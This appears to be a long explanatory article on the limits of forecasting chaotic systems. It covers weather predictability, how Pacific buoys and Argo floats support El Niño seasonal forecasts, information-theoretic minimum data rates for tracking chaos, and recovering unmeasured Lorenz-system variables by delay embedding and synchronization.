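More than half of GraphCast's apparent gain from a better starting state disappeared with the referee. Most of it came back, for a total of 75 per cent, when the matching changes were also applied to the model. The remaining gains of 31 and 21 per cent are closer to the benefit a more accurate starting state might bring. If errors double about every two days, a forecast with 21 per cent less error is about two-thirds of a day ahead.

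Even that figure may be too high. Each change was judged by how well Pangu-Weather then matched the actual weather, so Pangu-Weather's gain came partly from the selection and isn't an independent check. The two networks also learned from the same reanalysis and may share its mistakes. Vonich and Hakim call for tests against independent observations and with more models. They now say they are less certain that their 30-day forecasts are evidence of a longer intrinsic limit, because they can't tell where a meaningful match with the weather ends and overfitting begins.

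### What is still in dispute

Researchers disagree about how strongly errors in small motions affect large weather systems. Physics-based models show a strong effect and a limit of two to three weeks, but their twin experiments compare a model only with itself. Vonich and Hakim compared forecasts with real weather, but they adjusted their starting conditions using the weather that followed. An informative test would be to use those adjusted conditions to start a physics-based model that represents thunderstorms. If its forecasts also stayed accurate for a month, the case for a short limit would be much weaker. Vonich and Hakim suggest trying the adjusted conditions in physics-based models but have not yet reported such a test.

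Halving the present error would add about two days to forecasts, and a tenfold improvement several more, whether the physics-based models or Vonich and Hakim's original reading is right. Beyond that, the physics-based models imply gains of hours at most, while Vonich and Hakim's original reading implies that each further improvement in measuring the large systems would keep adding days.

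## How ocean measurements extend seasonal climate forecasts

Forecasters can't predict the weather on a given day more than two or three weeks ahead, but they can often say months ahead whether a season is likely to be warmer or wetter than usual. Most of this ability comes from the ocean. Warming the top 2.5 metres of the sea by one degree takes as much heat as warming the whole atmosphere above it by one degree, so an unusually warm patch of water can last for months while the weather over it changes daily. According to *Impact of the ocean in-situ observations on the ECMWF seasonal forecasting system* (2024), seasonal forecasts predict how the air responds to unusual conditions at the surface below it, mainly sea surface temperature. These conditions change the probability of different weather patterns.

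Suppose daily temperatures in a town typically differ from the seasonal normal by 5°C, and a three-month season contains about 15 independent spells of weather. The effects of those spells partly cancel, so the season's average typically differs from normal by only 5/√15, or about 1.3°C. If a warm ocean adds 1°C, the chance that any one day is warmer than normal rises from 50 to 58 per cent, while the chance that the season's average is above normal rises from 50 to 78 per cent.

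Better ocean measurements could make forecasters more certain of the extra degree, but they could not raise the 78 per cent, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the 15 spells of weather, which nobody can predict months ahead.

### How El Niño develops

The most useful of these slow ocean changes is El Niño, a warming of the central and eastern tropical Pacific that returns every two to seven years. La Niña is the corresponding cooling. In a normal year, the trade winds blow westward along the equator and push warm surface water towards Indonesia. This makes the thermocline, the boundary between the warm upper water and the cold water below, deep in the west and shallow in the east, where cold water wells up off South America.

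1. Over many months, extra warm water builds up below the surface along the equator, mostly in the west.
2. The trade winds weaken, often because of a westerly wind burst, a spell of strong wind blowing the opposite way over the western Pacific.
3. The change in wind sets off a Kelvin wave, a pulse that travels east along the equator and pushes the thermocline down as it passes. At about 2.5 metres per second, it takes over two months to cross the ocean.
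4. In the east, the water that wells up is now warmer, so the surface warms.
5. The smaller temperature difference between east and west weakens the trade winds further, which warms the east even more. Rain follows the warm water eastward, and the event usually peaks around December.
6. Warm water drains away from the equator, the thermocline rises again and the event ends.

Measuring warm water below the surface gives forecasters months of warning before the surface changes. In November 2026, during a strong El Niño, water at some depths in the eastern Pacific was more than 10°C warmer than average, according to Jornal do Comércio's *El Niño se intensifica e pode atingir nível histórico* (2026). The largest departures from average at the surface were a little over 4°C.

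### From the surprise of 1982 to buoys and floats

Nobody predicted the El Niño of 1982–83, then the strongest of the century, or even detected it until it was nearly at its peak, according to *Building TAO*, from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). Satellites were measuring sea surface temperature, but haze from a volcanic eruption in Mexico in the spring of 1982 made their readings too cold.

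Oceanographers had few measurements from below the surface. Merchant ships dropped temperature probes along a few routes, once a month at best, which *White Paper #3*, a review of El Niño research, describes as barely enough to detect the slow waves that travel west. Tide gauges on islands gave more frequent readings, but the equator has no islands nearby for more than 7,000 km between the Line Islands and the Galápagos, so nobody could observe a Kelvin wave during the month or so it takes to cross that gap.

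In 1983 the NOAA scientist Stan Hayes began guiding the development of a cheap moored buoy, according to McPhaden's *TOGA-TAO and the 1991-93 El Niño-Southern Oscillation Event*. Each buoy measures the wind, the air and the sea surface, along with the water temperature at ten depths down to 500 metres, and sends the readings ashore by satellite. By December 1994, after 83 cruises by ships from six countries, NOAA and its partners had nearly 70 buoys in place across the Pacific, forming the Tropical Atmosphere Ocean (TAO) array. In 2000 Japan took over the western end of the array with its own TRITON buoys.

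Seventy buoys can cover the tropical Pacific because the waves they need to track are large. *Evaluation of the Tropical Pacific Observing System* (Fujii, Cummings and colleagues, 2015) estimates that tracking these waves requires buoys spaced 500 to 1,000 km apart from east to west and about 200 km from north to south. A Kelvin wave takes around five days to travel 1,000 km, so daily readings are more than frequent enough to follow it.

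The international Argo programme has deployed drifting floats since about 2000. Every ten days, each float measures temperature and salinity as it rises from a depth of 2,000 metres, then transmits the results from the surface. Argo has collected over three million of these profiles in 25 years, at less than $250 each, according to *Argo at a Crossroads* (Dove, Forget and colleagues, 2026). A ship-based profile costs more than $10,000.

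A float takes a reading about every metre of depth, whereas a buoy's sensors are 20 to 50 metres apart near the thermocline, which can cause errors in estimating the thermocline's depth. But a buoy reports every hour from the same place, while currents carry floats away from the equator, where El Niño's waves travel. Since 2014, faster satellite links have shortened the time that new floats spend at the surface, which helps them stay near the equator.

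### What forecasts lose without the data

Researchers can estimate what these instruments contribute by repeating old forecasts with some of the observations left out. Fujii and colleagues reviewed several of these observing-system experiments. The NOAA and Japanese forecasts in the table started four times a year from 2004 to 2011, and their errors are for sea surface temperature in the regions that define El Niño.

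| Forecasting system | Data left out | Effect on El Niño forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Two NOAA models | Buoys | Error 5 to 15% larger |
| Japan's model, first four months | Buoys | Error 3.5% larger in the east, 5.8% larger further west |
| ECMWF, earlier system | Each network in turn | Every network added skill |
| ECMWF, later system | Each network in turn | No significant change |

These gains are modest. If error grows in proportion to the length of the forecast, a six-month forecast that has 10 per cent more error without the buoys is as accurate as a 6.6-month forecast with them. The buoys would then extend the forecast by less than three weeks.

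In the NOAA models, leaving out Argo hurt forecasts less than leaving out the buoys, except in the westernmost region. In Japan's model, Argo mattered more than the buoys at most forecast lengths, and its benefit for the eastern Pacific grew with the length of the forecast. Oddly, in that model, using only the buoys closest to the equator made eastern Pacific forecasts up to eight months ahead worse than using no buoys. Fujii and colleagues suggest that the equatorial buoys may need to be combined with the outer ones.

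Model error partly explains why the gains are small and uneven. Over several months, a model of the ocean and atmosphere drifts from the observed state towards its own climate. Fujii and colleagues regard this drift as a major obstacle to using the data fully. The later ECMWF system corrected such biases with information from earlier observations, so forecasts that left out an observing network may still have benefited indirectly from that network's earlier data.

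The 2024 ECMWF paper compares forecasts for 1993 to 2015 made with and without measurements from below the ocean surface. Both sets used the observed surface temperature. In the tropical Pacific, leaving out the subsurface data barely changed the forecast surface temperature in the first month and changed it most five to seven months ahead. The error in subsurface heat moved east along the equator and then grew as it weakened or strengthened the winds, which fed back on the ocean.

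Adding subsurface data also enlarged a false warming trend. In forecasts starting in May, the central Pacific warmed by 0.5°C per decade with all the data and by 0.2°C without the subsurface data, while the real ocean showed no significant trend. The observing network had changed over those years, notably when Argo arrived, so early and late forecasts started with different biases, and the difference looked like warming. This is a reason to keep an observing network consistent as well as large.

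The historical record shows even less benefit from the buoys. Kumar and colleagues (2015), in work summarised by NOAA, followed forecast skill from 1982 onwards and found no clear improvement from the growth in subsurface observations in forecasts up to six months ahead. A modern model forecasts 1958–78, long before the array, about as skilfully overall as it forecasts 1979–2014. Skill even fell after about 2000, as Argo was growing, probably because El Niños became weaker and so harder to distinguish from random variation.

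The record mixes the effect of new instruments with changes in the climate, so it doesn't show that the instruments are useless. But surface data and winds already contain much of the information. A model kept close to the observed surface temperature develops fairly realistic conditions below the surface, although they are least realistic in the far east, where the thermocline is shallowest. In August 2026 CLIVAR, an international climate-research programme, reported experiments with several global systems in which leaving out satellite measurements of surface temperature degraded the results more than leaving out any other data tested, including the floats. Those experiments were not specific to El Niño.

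### The buoys that failed

In 2012, budget cuts stopped NOAA from properly maintaining its 55 buoys, according to Physics Today's *NOAA struggles to maintain Pacific weather prediction system* (2014). From 2013 the buoys returned only about 40 per cent of their data. Upkeep cost about $10 million a year, less than 1 per cent of NOAA's budget, according to Insurance Journal's *National Weather Service Warns Accuracy of Forecasts in Danger Over Damaged Buoys* (2014).

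Fujii and colleagues compared the maps of ocean temperature that five centres produced before and after the failures. The maps looked alike in the summer of 2010, but in the summer of 2013 they differed in how far east the warm subsurface water reached, the feature forecasters watch to judge whether an El Niño is coming. Fujii and colleagues caution that this is a single case.

In early 2014 a large pulse of warm water was moving east across the Pacific. Tim Stockdale, a forecaster at ECMWF, regretted the state of the buoy array but told The Guardian (*Predicting El Niño blindfolded?*) that the signal was already big enough to be confident of an El Niño that year. That El Niño did not develop, but a very strong one arrived a year later.

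The missing buoys were probably not the main reason. Forecasters could see the warm water before it faded. Warm water had built up and faded in the same way in 2012, when most of the buoys were still working in spring. NOAA sent six repair cruises in 2014 and got the array back above its target of 80 per cent data return from November, according to GOOS's *NOAA TAO Equatorial Pacific Ocean Data Availability Exceeds Targets*.

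A later test, also of a single event, showed a clearer benefit. Hackert and colleagues simulated the 2015 El Niño with and without the buoy data, and the simulation that included the data better forecast the warming off South America, according to Eos' *Bolstered by buoys predicting El Niño*.

### Wind bursts and the spring barrier

Weather explains much of why the 2014 El Niño forecasts failed. Westerly wind bursts last from a few days to a few weeks, and forecasters can't predict them any further ahead than other weather. After the bursts of early 2014, the winds that should have reinforced the warming did not come. Hu and Fedorov (2016) attribute the stall mainly to an exceptionally strong easterly burst in June, and forecasters could not have predicted that burst in March from any ocean measurements.

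Chance affects El Niño and La Niña forecasts most in the northern spring. Forecasts that run through March, April and May lose accuracy quickly, an effect called the spring predictability barrier. Existing events usually fade then, and the temperature contrast along the equator is weak, so the ocean and the winds influence each other less. The remaining signal is small enough for a few weeks of unusual wind to change it. In summer, the feedback between wind and water strengthens and amplifies any existing anomaly. A forecast made in June for December is therefore usually better than one made in February for August, although both are made six months ahead.

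Better ocean data can lower the spring predictability barrier, because heat stored below the surface persists through spring. In the 2024 ECMWF experiments, differences in the starting state of the tropical Pacific grew more in forecasts started in May than in those started in November. But better data can't remove the barrier while the next wind burst remains unknown.

### How far ahead models can forecast El Niño

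Physics-based models usually give useful forecasts of El Niño six months to a year ahead, depending on the starting month. AI models have forecast it further ahead in tests on past events. Ham, Kim and Luo (2019), in *Deep learning for multi-year ENSO forecasts*, trained a neural network on maps of sea temperature and upper-ocean heat. The observed record contains too few El Niños to learn from, so they trained it first on climate-model simulations and then on a reanalysis. Its forecasts had a correlation above 0.5 with the observed temperatures up to 17 months ahead.

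A correlation of 0.5 is a low threshold. A forecast that just meets it accounts for only a quarter of the variation from year to year, and its typical error is about 87 per cent of the error from always predicting the average.

Zhao and colleagues (2024) made skillful forecasts 16 to 18 months ahead without a neural network. They used equations for about ten quantities, such as the volume of warm water along the equator and the average surface temperature of several ocean regions. Forecast skill at these ranges seems to depend on measuring a few large features well over many years.

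### The forecasts for 2026

In December 2025, as a weak La Niña faded, NOAA expected neutral conditions before April and a possible El Niño in the second half of 2026, according to WLRN's *La Niña peaks in strength* (2025). That forecast extended across the spring predictability barrier. By May, The Guardian reported that a "super El Niño" was expected. Brazil's government reported El Niño conditions in June, so the December outlook was right about the change but slightly late on the timing.

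NOAA measures El Niño's strength by taking a three-month average of how much warmer than usual the central equatorial Pacific is and subtracting the same figure for the tropics as a whole. The Watchers' *El Niño reaches 2.0°C on NOAA's index* (2026) compares the 2026 event with the strongest earlier ones.

| El Niño | August–October index | Peak | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982–83 | 1.64°C | 2.40°C | 0.76°C |
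| 1997–98 | 2.07°C | 2.28°C | 0.21°C |
| 2015–16 | 1.80°C | 2.25°C | 0.45°C |
| 2026 | 1.97°C | not yet reached | |

If the 2026 index rises as much as in one of these earlier events, it will peak between 2.18 and 2.73°C. NOAA calls an event historic when the index reaches 2.5°C. On 8 October it put the chance of a historic event in October to December at 83 per cent. On 12 November it cut this to about 60 per cent, as Diario Huarpe's *El Niño sigue creciendo y la NOAA advierte que podría romper récords* (2026) reports, although the surface was still warming.

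By then, nearly half of the three-month period had passed. Forecasters had known for months that a strong El Niño was coming, but they still could not tell whether it would break the record, which depended on a few tenths of a degree. The outcome won't show whether 83 or 60 per cent was the better estimate, because both allow for either result.

### Who pays for the arrays

The array has not returned to its old size. According to The Japan Times' *Japan's budget cutbacks handicap monitoring of changes in Pacific Ocean* (2016), Japan had cut its western Pacific buoys by about half by 2016 and planned to remove four or five more in 2017. An international project is redesigning the whole tropical Pacific network to use buoys, floats and satellites together.

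In 2026 the Trump administration proposed cutting NOAA's budget by 40 per cent while slightly increasing funding for the weather service. Former officials and other experts told The Guardian that the cuts to climate programmes threaten ocean buoy networks. A weather service spokesperson replied that a wealth of data still comes in every day.

The United States also funds half of Argo, through research grants from several agencies instead of a permanent budget line. Argo's targets are 2,500 standard floats, 1,200 that go deeper and 1,000 that also measure ocean chemistry. Dove and colleagues consider these numbers close to the minimum for tracking the climate, though they belong to an American panel that plans ocean observations and are arguing for more of them.

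### A longer horizon or a different forecast

Forecasters can now usually predict an El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific, half a year ahead. In 1982 they did not recognise a record one while it was happening. Measurements from buoys and floats account for only part of this improvement. Better models and a better understanding of ocean waves also contributed, and experiments that leave out the buoy data find that forecast errors grow by at most 15 per cent.

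Ocean measurements made it possible to forecast the odds for a whole season, which can be predicted further ahead than daily weather because the ocean changes slowly. They have not extended how far ahead daily weather on land can be forecast. NOAA's outlook for the winter of 2026–27 favours extra rain across the southern United States, from California to Florida. But as MundoNow's *El Niño Could Reach Historic Intensity* (2026) points out, the outlook doesn't determine how many storms each city will get.

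## The least information needed to keep track of a chaotic system

The buoys in the Pacific let oceanographers follow warm water as it moves, and each day's readings correct the error that has built up since the day before. Engineers call this tracking, or state estimation. It requires keeping the error in the estimate of the present state within a fixed bound for as long as measurements continue, whereas forecasting requires predicting a future state using only measurements made up to now.

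Forecasting a chaotic system can be much harder than keeping track of it. In Heninger's pinball, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce. Suppose a camera records where the ball strikes each disc to within 1 mm. A forecast from one strike is off by about 25 mm after two bounces, more than a disc's radius. But the same camera can follow the ball for as long as it stays in play, because the error grows to only about 5 mm before the camera records the next strike and reduces it to 1 mm.

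Tracking a chaotic system still requires a steady supply of data, and information theory gives the minimum rate. It measures information in bits. One bit answers one yes-or-no question, so it can halve the range of states the system might be in.

### Where the new information comes from

A simple example is a system whose state is a number between 0 and 1, written in binary, such as 0.0110… At each step the number doubles and loses any whole part. Doubling a binary number moves every digit one place to the left, so an observer who can read only the first ten digits sees the eleventh after one step and the twelfth after two. Earlier readings contained no information about these digits. The observer therefore gains one new bit per step, although the starting state already contained every digit.

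*Control Capacity* (2017) describes a growing state as a stack of bits that moves upward. Any small random disturbances add new bits at the bottom, and these rise until they matter too.

Mathematicians define the rate of new information by dividing the state space into a finite number of cells and recording which cell the system occupies at each step. The Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy is the average number of bits that each new entry adds to the record, for whichever division makes this number largest. Pesin's formula, named after the mathematician Yakov Pesin, relates it to the Lyapunov exponents:

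entropy in bits per unit of time = (sum of the positive Lyapunov exponents) / ln 2

Only the directions in which errors grow add to a system's entropy. The baker's map, for example, doubles horizontal errors and halves vertical ones at each step, but its entropy is still one bit per step because the halving doesn't cancel the doubling.

For the formula to hold, the equations must be smooth, and the states that the system visits over a long run must be spread smoothly along the growing directions (Kawan, 2018, *On the relation between topological entropy and restoration entropy*). Otherwise the sum of the positive exponents is only an upper limit on the rate at which the system produces information, a result known as Ruelle's inequality. In Lorenz's three equations, for example, the fluid stays at rest for ever if x, y and z are all exactly zero. Errors near this state grow very fast, so its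 largest exponent is positive, but a system that never moves produces no information.

### The data-rate theorem

In the simplest tracking problem, a single number x follows the rule x(k+1) = a·x(k), where |a| is greater than 1. A sensor measures x and sends R bits at each step to an observer who knows a but can't see x. According to the data-rate theorem, the observer can keep the error in their estimate of x from growing without limit if R is greater than log₂|a|, but not if R is smaller.

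Counting intervals shows why. Suppose the observer knows at the start only that x lies somewhere in an interval of width L. After k steps, the possible values fill an interval of width |a|ᵏL. By then the observer has received Rk bits, which can form at most 2^(Rk) different messages. Each message leads to one estimate, and an estimate that must be right to within ε can serve for an interval of width 2ε. The estimates together must cover every possible value:

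2^(Rk) × 2ε ≥ |a|ᵏ × L

Taking logarithms to base 2 and dividing by k gives

R ≥ log₂|a| + (1/k) × log₂(L/2ε)

The last term fades as k grows, leaving log₂|a|.

A rate above log₂|a| bits per step is enough. The sensor can divide the current interval into 2ᴿ equal pieces and send the number of the piece that contains x. The dynamics widen the interval by a factor of |a| at each step, and the message narrows it by a factor of 2ᴿ. If a is 3, the threshold is about 1.58 bits per step. The interval grows by half at each step with one bit and shrinks by a quarter with two. Eight bits every five steps, an average of 1.6 per step, is just enough, because the interval widens 243-fold over those steps and the message narrows it 256-fold.

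When the state consists of several numbers, the threshold is the sum of the logarithms of all the growth factors above 1. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) credits similar theorems for systems with random disturbances to Nair and Evans and to Sahai and Mitter. Disturbances prevent the error from shrinking to zero, but a channel can still keep it bounded. These theorems apply to control as well as observation, because a controller must know the digits that become visible in order to cancel them.

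### What different guarantees cost

In a nonlinear system, errors grow faster in some states than in others, so the minimum bit rate depends on how strict the tracking guarantee must be.

The weakest useful guarantee is that the error never exceeds a chosen tolerance, provided that the first estimate is accurate enough. Kawan credits Savkin with showing that the least information rate for this is the topological entropy. It is calculated from the largest number of starting states that an observer with resolution ε could tell apart within n steps, meaning that any two of them are at least ε apart at some step. In a chaotic system this number grows roughly as 2^(hn), and the topological entropy is the value that h approaches as ε becomes very small. It is at least as large as the entropy in Pesin's formula, which describes typical behaviour, because it allows for every behaviour the system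 can show.

Liberzon and Mitra asked how much information per unit time is needed to make the error shrink at a chosen exponential rate, and called this quantity estimation entropy. *Exponential state estimation, entropy and Lyapunov exponents* (2016) notes that it equals the topological entropy when the chosen rate is zero. If x doubles at every step, one bit per step holds the error constant and two bits per step halve it each time. *State Estimation of Continuous-time Dynamical Systems with Uncertain Inputs with Bounded Variation* (2020) proves by a counting argument that no method with a fixed bit rate can work at a rate below the paper's version of this entropy.

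Matveev and Pogromsky studied stricter guarantees, for which the lowest data rate is the restoration entropy. If all the states within a tiny distance δ of some point evolve for a time t, covering the resulting set takes some minimum number N of balls of radius δ. For the starting point that gives the largest N, (log N)/t approaches the restoration entropy as t grows.

| What the tracker guarantees | Least bit rate |
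|---|---|
| The error stays below a chosen tolerance | Topological entropy |
| The error shrinks at a chosen exponential rate | Estimation entropy |
| The error stays within a fixed multiple of the first error | Restoration entropy |
| As in the row above, and the error also shrinks exponentially at some rate | Restoration entropy |

Kawan, Matveev and Pogromsky (2020) explain in *Remote state estimation problem* that the last two guarantees have the same threshold because the last one allows any rate of shrinkage, however slow.

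The stricter guarantees usually require more information, as Kawan proved for most Anosov diffeomorphisms, a well-understood class of chaotic systems. But a tracker that meets them is more robust. A tiny change in the equations can make the topological entropy jump, so a scheme with a data rate close to the entropy may fail if the model is slightly wrong.

### Pinball and the Lorenz system in bits

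Keeping track of a pinball takes at least log₂5, or about 2.3, bits per bounce while the ball is in play. Heninger's factor of five for the growth of errors at each bounce is a lower bound, so the true minimum may be higher. A camera that narrows the ball's position to one of eight equal zones at each bounce supplies three bits, which is enough if errors grow only fivefold.

*Machine Learning for the Physics of Climate* (2024) gives the Lorenz system's one positive Lyapunov exponent as 0.91. By Pesin's formula, a forecast therefore loses 1.3 bits of information per unit of time. An observer could follow a typical trajectory by receiving an average of about four bits every three units of time.

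The restoration entropy of the same system is 17.06 bits per unit of time, about 13 times as much. Kawan, Hafstein and Giesl (2021) reproduced the exact value to ten digits with the algorithm in *A subgradient algorithm for data-rate optimization in the remote state estimation problem*. The value is so much higher because of the state in which the fluid is at rest. Errors near that state grow at a rate of about 11.8 per unit of time, and dividing the rate by ln 2 gives 17.06 bits. Trajectories seldom come close to the rest state, but an observer who must keep the error in proportion to its initial size everywhere needs enough channel capacity to track the system there too.

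An engineer who sized a sensor link for the average data rate could lose track of the system near its resting state, where the required rate is higher. Storing data in advance would not help, because the sensor cannot yet measure the digits needed there.

### Few bits, but expensive ones

Each doubling time added to a forecast requires one more bit, so the number of bits grows only in proportion to the forecast's length, even though precision must improve exponentially.

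Forecasting 12 bounces of a pinball takes about 28 bits of information at launch, the last of which describes a distance the width of an atom. Tracking the ball through those bounces takes the same number of bits, but they arrive a few at a time, and each describes a distance that an ordinary camera can see. Extending the forecast to 24 bounces would take another 28 bits at launch, but no instrument could supply them because they would describe distances thousands of times smaller than a proton.

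The physical resources needed for sensing therefore depend on how much it takes to gain each additional useful bit. Averaging soon becomes demanding because each extra bit quadruples the number of readings, and changing the method can take far fewer resources. A single radar measurement of the distance to Apophis, accurate to one part in 100 million, supplied about 27 bits.

Most of those bits contained information astronomers already had. The new information in a measurement, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which it reduces the uncertainty. The radar's roughly hundredfold cut in the uncertainty for 2029 therefore provided between six and seven bits, and the Webb telescope's 32-fold cut for asteroid 2024 YR4 provided five.

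Cooling or shielding an instrument can remove some of the noise that hides the next bit, but not the quantum uncertainty that Heninger and Johnson describe.

### Systems with many growing directions

Errors grow in one direction in the Lorenz system, but in dozens or hundreds of directions in models of the atmosphere. *Fluctuations, Response, and Resonances in a Simple Atmospheric Model* (2016) found 28 such directions in a model that leaves out the processes by which storms draw energy from temperature contrasts. The model's entropy rate was about 2 nats, or three bits, per day. *Predictability of large-scale atmospheric motions* (2017) found 102 such directions in a fuller model with 1,449 variables, where the fastest-growing errors doubled in about three days.

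De Cruz, Schubert and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Lyapunov instability properties of high-dimensional atmospheric and climate models*, used a global model called PUMA with a grid spacing of about 250 km and ten levels. Small errors grew in 61 directions when they set the temperature contrast between the equator and the poles to 50 degrees, and in 68 when they set it to 60. A stronger contrast produces stronger storms, so the same atmosphere takes more bits to track.

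These rates are low. In the 1,449-variable model, errors grow in 102 directions, none faster than 0.23 per day, so together these directions produce at most 102 × 0.23 / ln 2, or about 34 bits per day. That is roughly the information in four typed characters. Mathematicians have not established that Pesin's formula holds exactly for atmospheric models, but this upper limit does not depend on it.

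Directions in which errors grow very slowly add almost nothing to the information needed to track a chaotic system. In the 2017 study, joining a simple atmosphere to an ocean produced many Lyapunov exponents close to zero, which came from the ocean's slow motion. This helps explain how about 70 buoys could track the main features of a whole ocean basin.

The information needed rises with the size and detail of the system. *Four-dimensional variational assimilation in the unstable subspace* (2009) used a ring of linked variables, another of Lorenz's simplified models, in three sizes. With 40, 60 and 80 variables, errors could grow in 13, 19 and 26 directions. The fastest-growing errors doubled in about two days at all three sizes, so the largest ring, with twice as many of these directions, took about twice as much information to track as the smallest.

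The real atmosphere contains far more detail than any of these models. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) quotes older estimates that the large-scale atmosphere's attractor has a dimension of 20 to 50, but puts the true figure much higher when thunderstorms and turbulence near the ground are included. PUMA, which does not simulate thunderstorms, gave a dimension of 173 to 187.

By Bandak and colleagues' figures, the smallest eddies in air near the ground are half a millimetre across and turn over in 0.02 seconds. A cubic metre holds about 8 billion of them. If each produced one bit per turnover, that cubic metre would produce roughly 400 billion bits per second. Nobody could track the atmosphere in that much detail, but weather forecasters need almost none of those bits. The useful ones concern large weather systems, which produce new information slowly.

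### Why most sensor output is redundant

ECMWF's archive grows by about 287 terabytes on an average day, according to *HiHa* (2024), which is tens of trillions of times more than 34 bits. The comparison is unfair, mainly because most of the archived bits repeat one another, but also because the archive includes forecasts as well as observations. It therefore doesn't show that meteorologists already collect far more than they need, or that better sensing can't help.

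Suppose a forecast already gives the temperature at some place to within 1 degree, and a thermometer there also has a random error of 1 degree. A computer may store the reading in 16 bits, but the reading adds only half a bit of useful information. N such thermometers side by side, with independent errors, together add ½ × log₂(1 + N) bits.

| Thermometers | Bits stored | Useful bits |
|---|---|---|
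| 1 | 16 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 160 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 1,600 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 16,000 | 5.0 |

Spreading the thermometers out helps because each then measures something the others don't. But neighbouring parts of the atmosphere are still alike, and *Neural Compression of Atmospheric States* (2024) uses such statistical regularities to store weather data in much less space.

A measurement may do little to help track a chaotic system if it only reduces error in a direction where errors shrink on their own. *Data assimilation for chaotic dynamics* (2020) reviews proofs that, with a perfect model, it is enough to control errors in the growing and neutral directions. When the model has random errors, directions where errors shrink slowly also need attention, because new error keeps entering them.

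Choosing the right readings can matter more than collecting many. *Data assimilation as a nonlinear dynamical systems problem* (2007) tested this in a simulated mid-latitude atmosphere. With a fixed set of observations, errors still grew in three directions, and the fastest-growing error doubled in about eight days. Adding an observation that moved to wherever errors were growing, and using it to correct only the growing pattern, left no growing directions and cut the typical error to less than a fifth of its previous value. The experiment assumed a perfect model of the atmosphere, so errors would be harder to control in a real one.

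Redundant sensors are also useful, both because overlapping readings expose faulty instruments and because the directions in which errors grow change with the weather. Nobody can say in advance which of a thousand thermometers will provide useful information tomorrow.

Real networks can't be expected to manage with the minimum information given by the theorems, because the theorems assume a sensor that measures the whole state exactly and is limited only in how much it can send. A thermometer measures one quantity in one place, and an error growing elsewhere may not affect its readings for days. A network can send plenty of bits and still lose track of the system if none of them carries information about the unmeasured quantities.

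## Recovering unmeasured variables from measured ones

Instruments usually measure only part of a chaotic system's state. But the unmeasured quantities affect the measured ones, so an observer can often work out the unmeasured ones from a record of the measured ones. The observer can do this with a good model of the system or, failing that, a long record of its past.

### A list of past values

Suppose an observer of the Lorenz system has a sensor for x and nothing else. A single reading, such as x = 4.111, fits countless combinations of y and z. Several readings in quick succession narrow these down, because they show how fast x is changing. Lorenz's first equation, dx/dt = 10(y − x), then gives y:

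y = x + (dx/dt)/10

Further readings show how that rate itself changes, which gives dy/dt, and the second equation gives z:

z = 28 − (dy/dt + y)/x

Popovich (2026), in *Contraction versus Recurrence*, gives the example of the state (4.111, 6.978, 13.847), where dx/dt is 28.67 and dy/dt is 51.2. The two formulas return the correct y and z.

This calculation needs Lorenz's equations, but in 1981 the mathematician Floris Takens proved that an observer can do without them. In a method called delay embedding, the observer keeps a list of recent values of one variable, taken at equal intervals. If the list contains more than twice as many values as the attractor has dimensions, no two states on the attractor share the same list, so the list can stand in for the state (Yap, Eftekhari and Wakin, 2014, *A First Analysis of the Stability of Takens' Embedding*).

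An attractor's dimension describes how the number of small boxes needed to cover it grows as the boxes shrink. Halving the width of the boxes doubles the number needed for a line and quadruples it for a surface. For the Lorenz attractor the number grows by a factor of about 4.1, so its dimension is about 2.05. A list of five values of x is enough because five is more than twice that dimension. Takens's original theorem used the dimension of the smooth space that contains the attractor, according to *Interdisciplinary application of nonlinear time series methods*. That space has three dimensions for the Lorenz system, so the original theorem would require seven values. Sauer, Yorke and Casdagli later extended the theorem to use the attractor's own dimension.

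The factor of two comes from geometry. A tangled string's shadow on a wall usually crosses itself, and at each crossing two different points of the string share one place in the shadow. In three dimensions, which is more than twice the string's one dimension, a slight movement almost always removes a crossing. Similarly, if a list has too few values, two states with different futures can produce the same list.

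Popovich's lists contain five values of x spaced 0.16 units of time apart. One of them is 7.66, 4.07, 6.26, 12.20, 8.76.

Recovery also depends on which variable is measured. Lorenz's equations stay the same if x and y both change sign, so every trajectory has a mirror image with the same z. An observer who measures only z can never tell which lobe the system is on, however many successive values they record. Takens's theorem holds for almost every choice of measurement, and z is one of the exceptions.

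### How noise and spacing spoil the list

The theorem assumes perfect readings. If each reading of x has an error of 0.1 and the readings are 0.02 time units apart, the estimate of y is typically off by 0.7. The estimate of z depends on how the rate of change of x changes, and at Popovich's example state it would be off by about 15, a third of its range. Taking readings closer together makes both estimates worse, because x changes less between readings while the noise stays the same.

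Spacing the readings far apart causes a different problem. In the Lorenz system, differences between states shrink quickly in one direction, so two states that are almost identical now may have been far apart five time units ago. Their lists of readings would then look quite different, and an observer comparing the lists would not notice that the states are nearly the same.

Yap and colleagues point out in *Stabilizing Embedology* (2016) that Takens's theorem gives different states different lists, but a small change in the list, such as one caused by noise, can still correspond to an arbitrarily large change in the state. The theorem also doesn't show how to choose the number of values or the spacing between them. Yap and colleagues note that people usually use more values than the minimum.

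### Feeding a measurement into a copy of the model

An observer who knows the equations can recover the missing variables more reliably. In 1990 the physicists Louis Pecora and Thomas Carroll showed that a copy of part of a chaotic system can fall into step with the original if it receives the right signal. This is called chaos synchronization. In the Lorenz system, the observer guesses y and z, then runs copies of the last two equations, using the measured x in both:

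dy′/dt = x(28 − z′) − y′

dz′/dt = xy′ − (8/3)z′

Here y′ and z′ are the copy's values. If a = y′ − y and b = z′ − z are its errors, subtracting the true equations gives

da/dt = −a − xb

db/dt = xa − (8/3)b

The terms with x move error between y and z without creating any. They cancel in the total squared error:

d(a² + b²)/dt = −2a² − (16/3)b²

The right-hand side is at most −2(a² + b²), so the copy's error shrinks at least as fast as exp(−t), whatever the starting guess. After seven time units it is at least a thousand times smaller. Two copies of the full system running independently would drift apart over the same period.

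The same algebra shows that if the sensor error in x never exceeds some amount, the copy's error eventually stays below about 29 times that amount. A slightly wrong model also keeps the error bounded. If the copy used 28.1 in place of 28, its error would settle below about 2 units.

Feeding the copy z instead of x fails, again because of the mirror image. A copy that starts with the wrong signs for x and y stays on the wrong lobe forever, because the true z is equally consistent with both sets of signs.

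In practice, a modeller may not want to replace a variable with a noisy reading. Nudging is a gentler method, which keeps the full model and adds a term that pulls it towards the measurement:

dx′/dt = 10(y′ − x′) + K(measured x − x′)

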